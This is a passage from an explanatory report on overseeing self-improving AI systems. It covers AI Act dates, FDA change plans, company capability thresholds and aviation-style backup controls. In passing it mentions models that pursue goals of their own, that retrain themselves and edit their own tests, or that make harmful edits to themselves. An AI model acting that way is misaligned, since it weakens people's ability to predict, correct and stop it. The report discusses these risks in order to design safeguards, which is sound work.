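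Under the Act's 2024 text, these rules apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the amended text is the one to check for compliance dates.

A change plan suits a system whose designers know what they want to change. The maker of the pneumonia program, for example, can list "retrain on images from the new scanner". The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have listed its edits, because it was built to find edits nobody had thought of. They could have restricted it to certain parts of its code, but such limits can reduce performance, as they did in the BOXBOX experiment. The FDA's requirements for tests, pass marks and combined effects would be easier to apply to such a system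 than the required list of changes.

### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

AI companies have written their own rules for when self-improvement becomes dangerous. These rules mostly set a threshold for what a model can do and list the precautions to take once a model reaches it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines two levels for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, and OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

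That sign would appear late. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold was clearly crossed. The framework also includes an earlier sign, an agent that surpasses human research scientists, but that sign is harder to measure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 distinguishes a model that substantially speeds up AI development from one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. The framework calls for tighter security around the second kind of model. Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before release and before large-scale internal use.

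Anthropic's policy of March 2025 set its first threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company needed stronger security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Companies can rewrite these rules themselves, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that relies more on published risk reports and plans for reducing risk.

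Where a threshold lies also depends on what counts as self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies include any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others include only AI that improves models with full autonomy. The industry met the first definition years ago, but Anthropic had not met the second in September 2026, when Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision.

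The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this question. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be much more dangerous in one than in another. A model that may rewrite only its prompt, with a person approving each change, needs fewer precautions than one that can retrain itself and edit its own tests.

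The company thresholds mostly measure capability and speed, but don't directly measure whether people can predict the next version or whether corrections to it still work. Stronger security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model, but does little to stop the model from making harmful edits to itself.

### Where an aircraft is easier to control

Aviation's lessons are most useful where engineers can state a limit exactly. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each of three axes, and the laws of motion connect those gains to what the aircraft does next. But a coding agent can change any line of its harness, and no equation predicts how that will affect its behaviour. Engineers also know which angles and speeds an aircraft can survive, but nobody has similarly worked out which states are safe for a company's software or its customers' trust.

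Part of the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states can still be mapped. An office mail filter that can only move messages between folders stays in a recoverable state, because somebody can move them back. If it can also delete mail permanently or send replies, some of its actions can't be undone. Where no exact limit applies, a supervisor has to judge each action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. The system strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible remains probabilistic. Recoverability, which Wang and Qi made a condition for unattended operation, therefore has to cover the agent's actions as well as its code.

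An equivalent of the reserve controller is harder to find for a self-modifying agent. The Boeing 777's backup came from an aircraft with decades of service. The agent's previous version may be only an hour old and may not be simple. It may also contain the same fault as the new version, which inherited most of its code. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers have this worry about digital controls, where a software fault affects every identical copy at once, and that their established defence is a backup with a different design. For a coding agent, the backup could be a small program written by people that only stops the agent, cuts off its access and restores a version that people have examined. This program can't finish the agent's work, so stopping is safe only when the work can wait. Most coding tasks can wait, unlike the control of an aircraft in flight.
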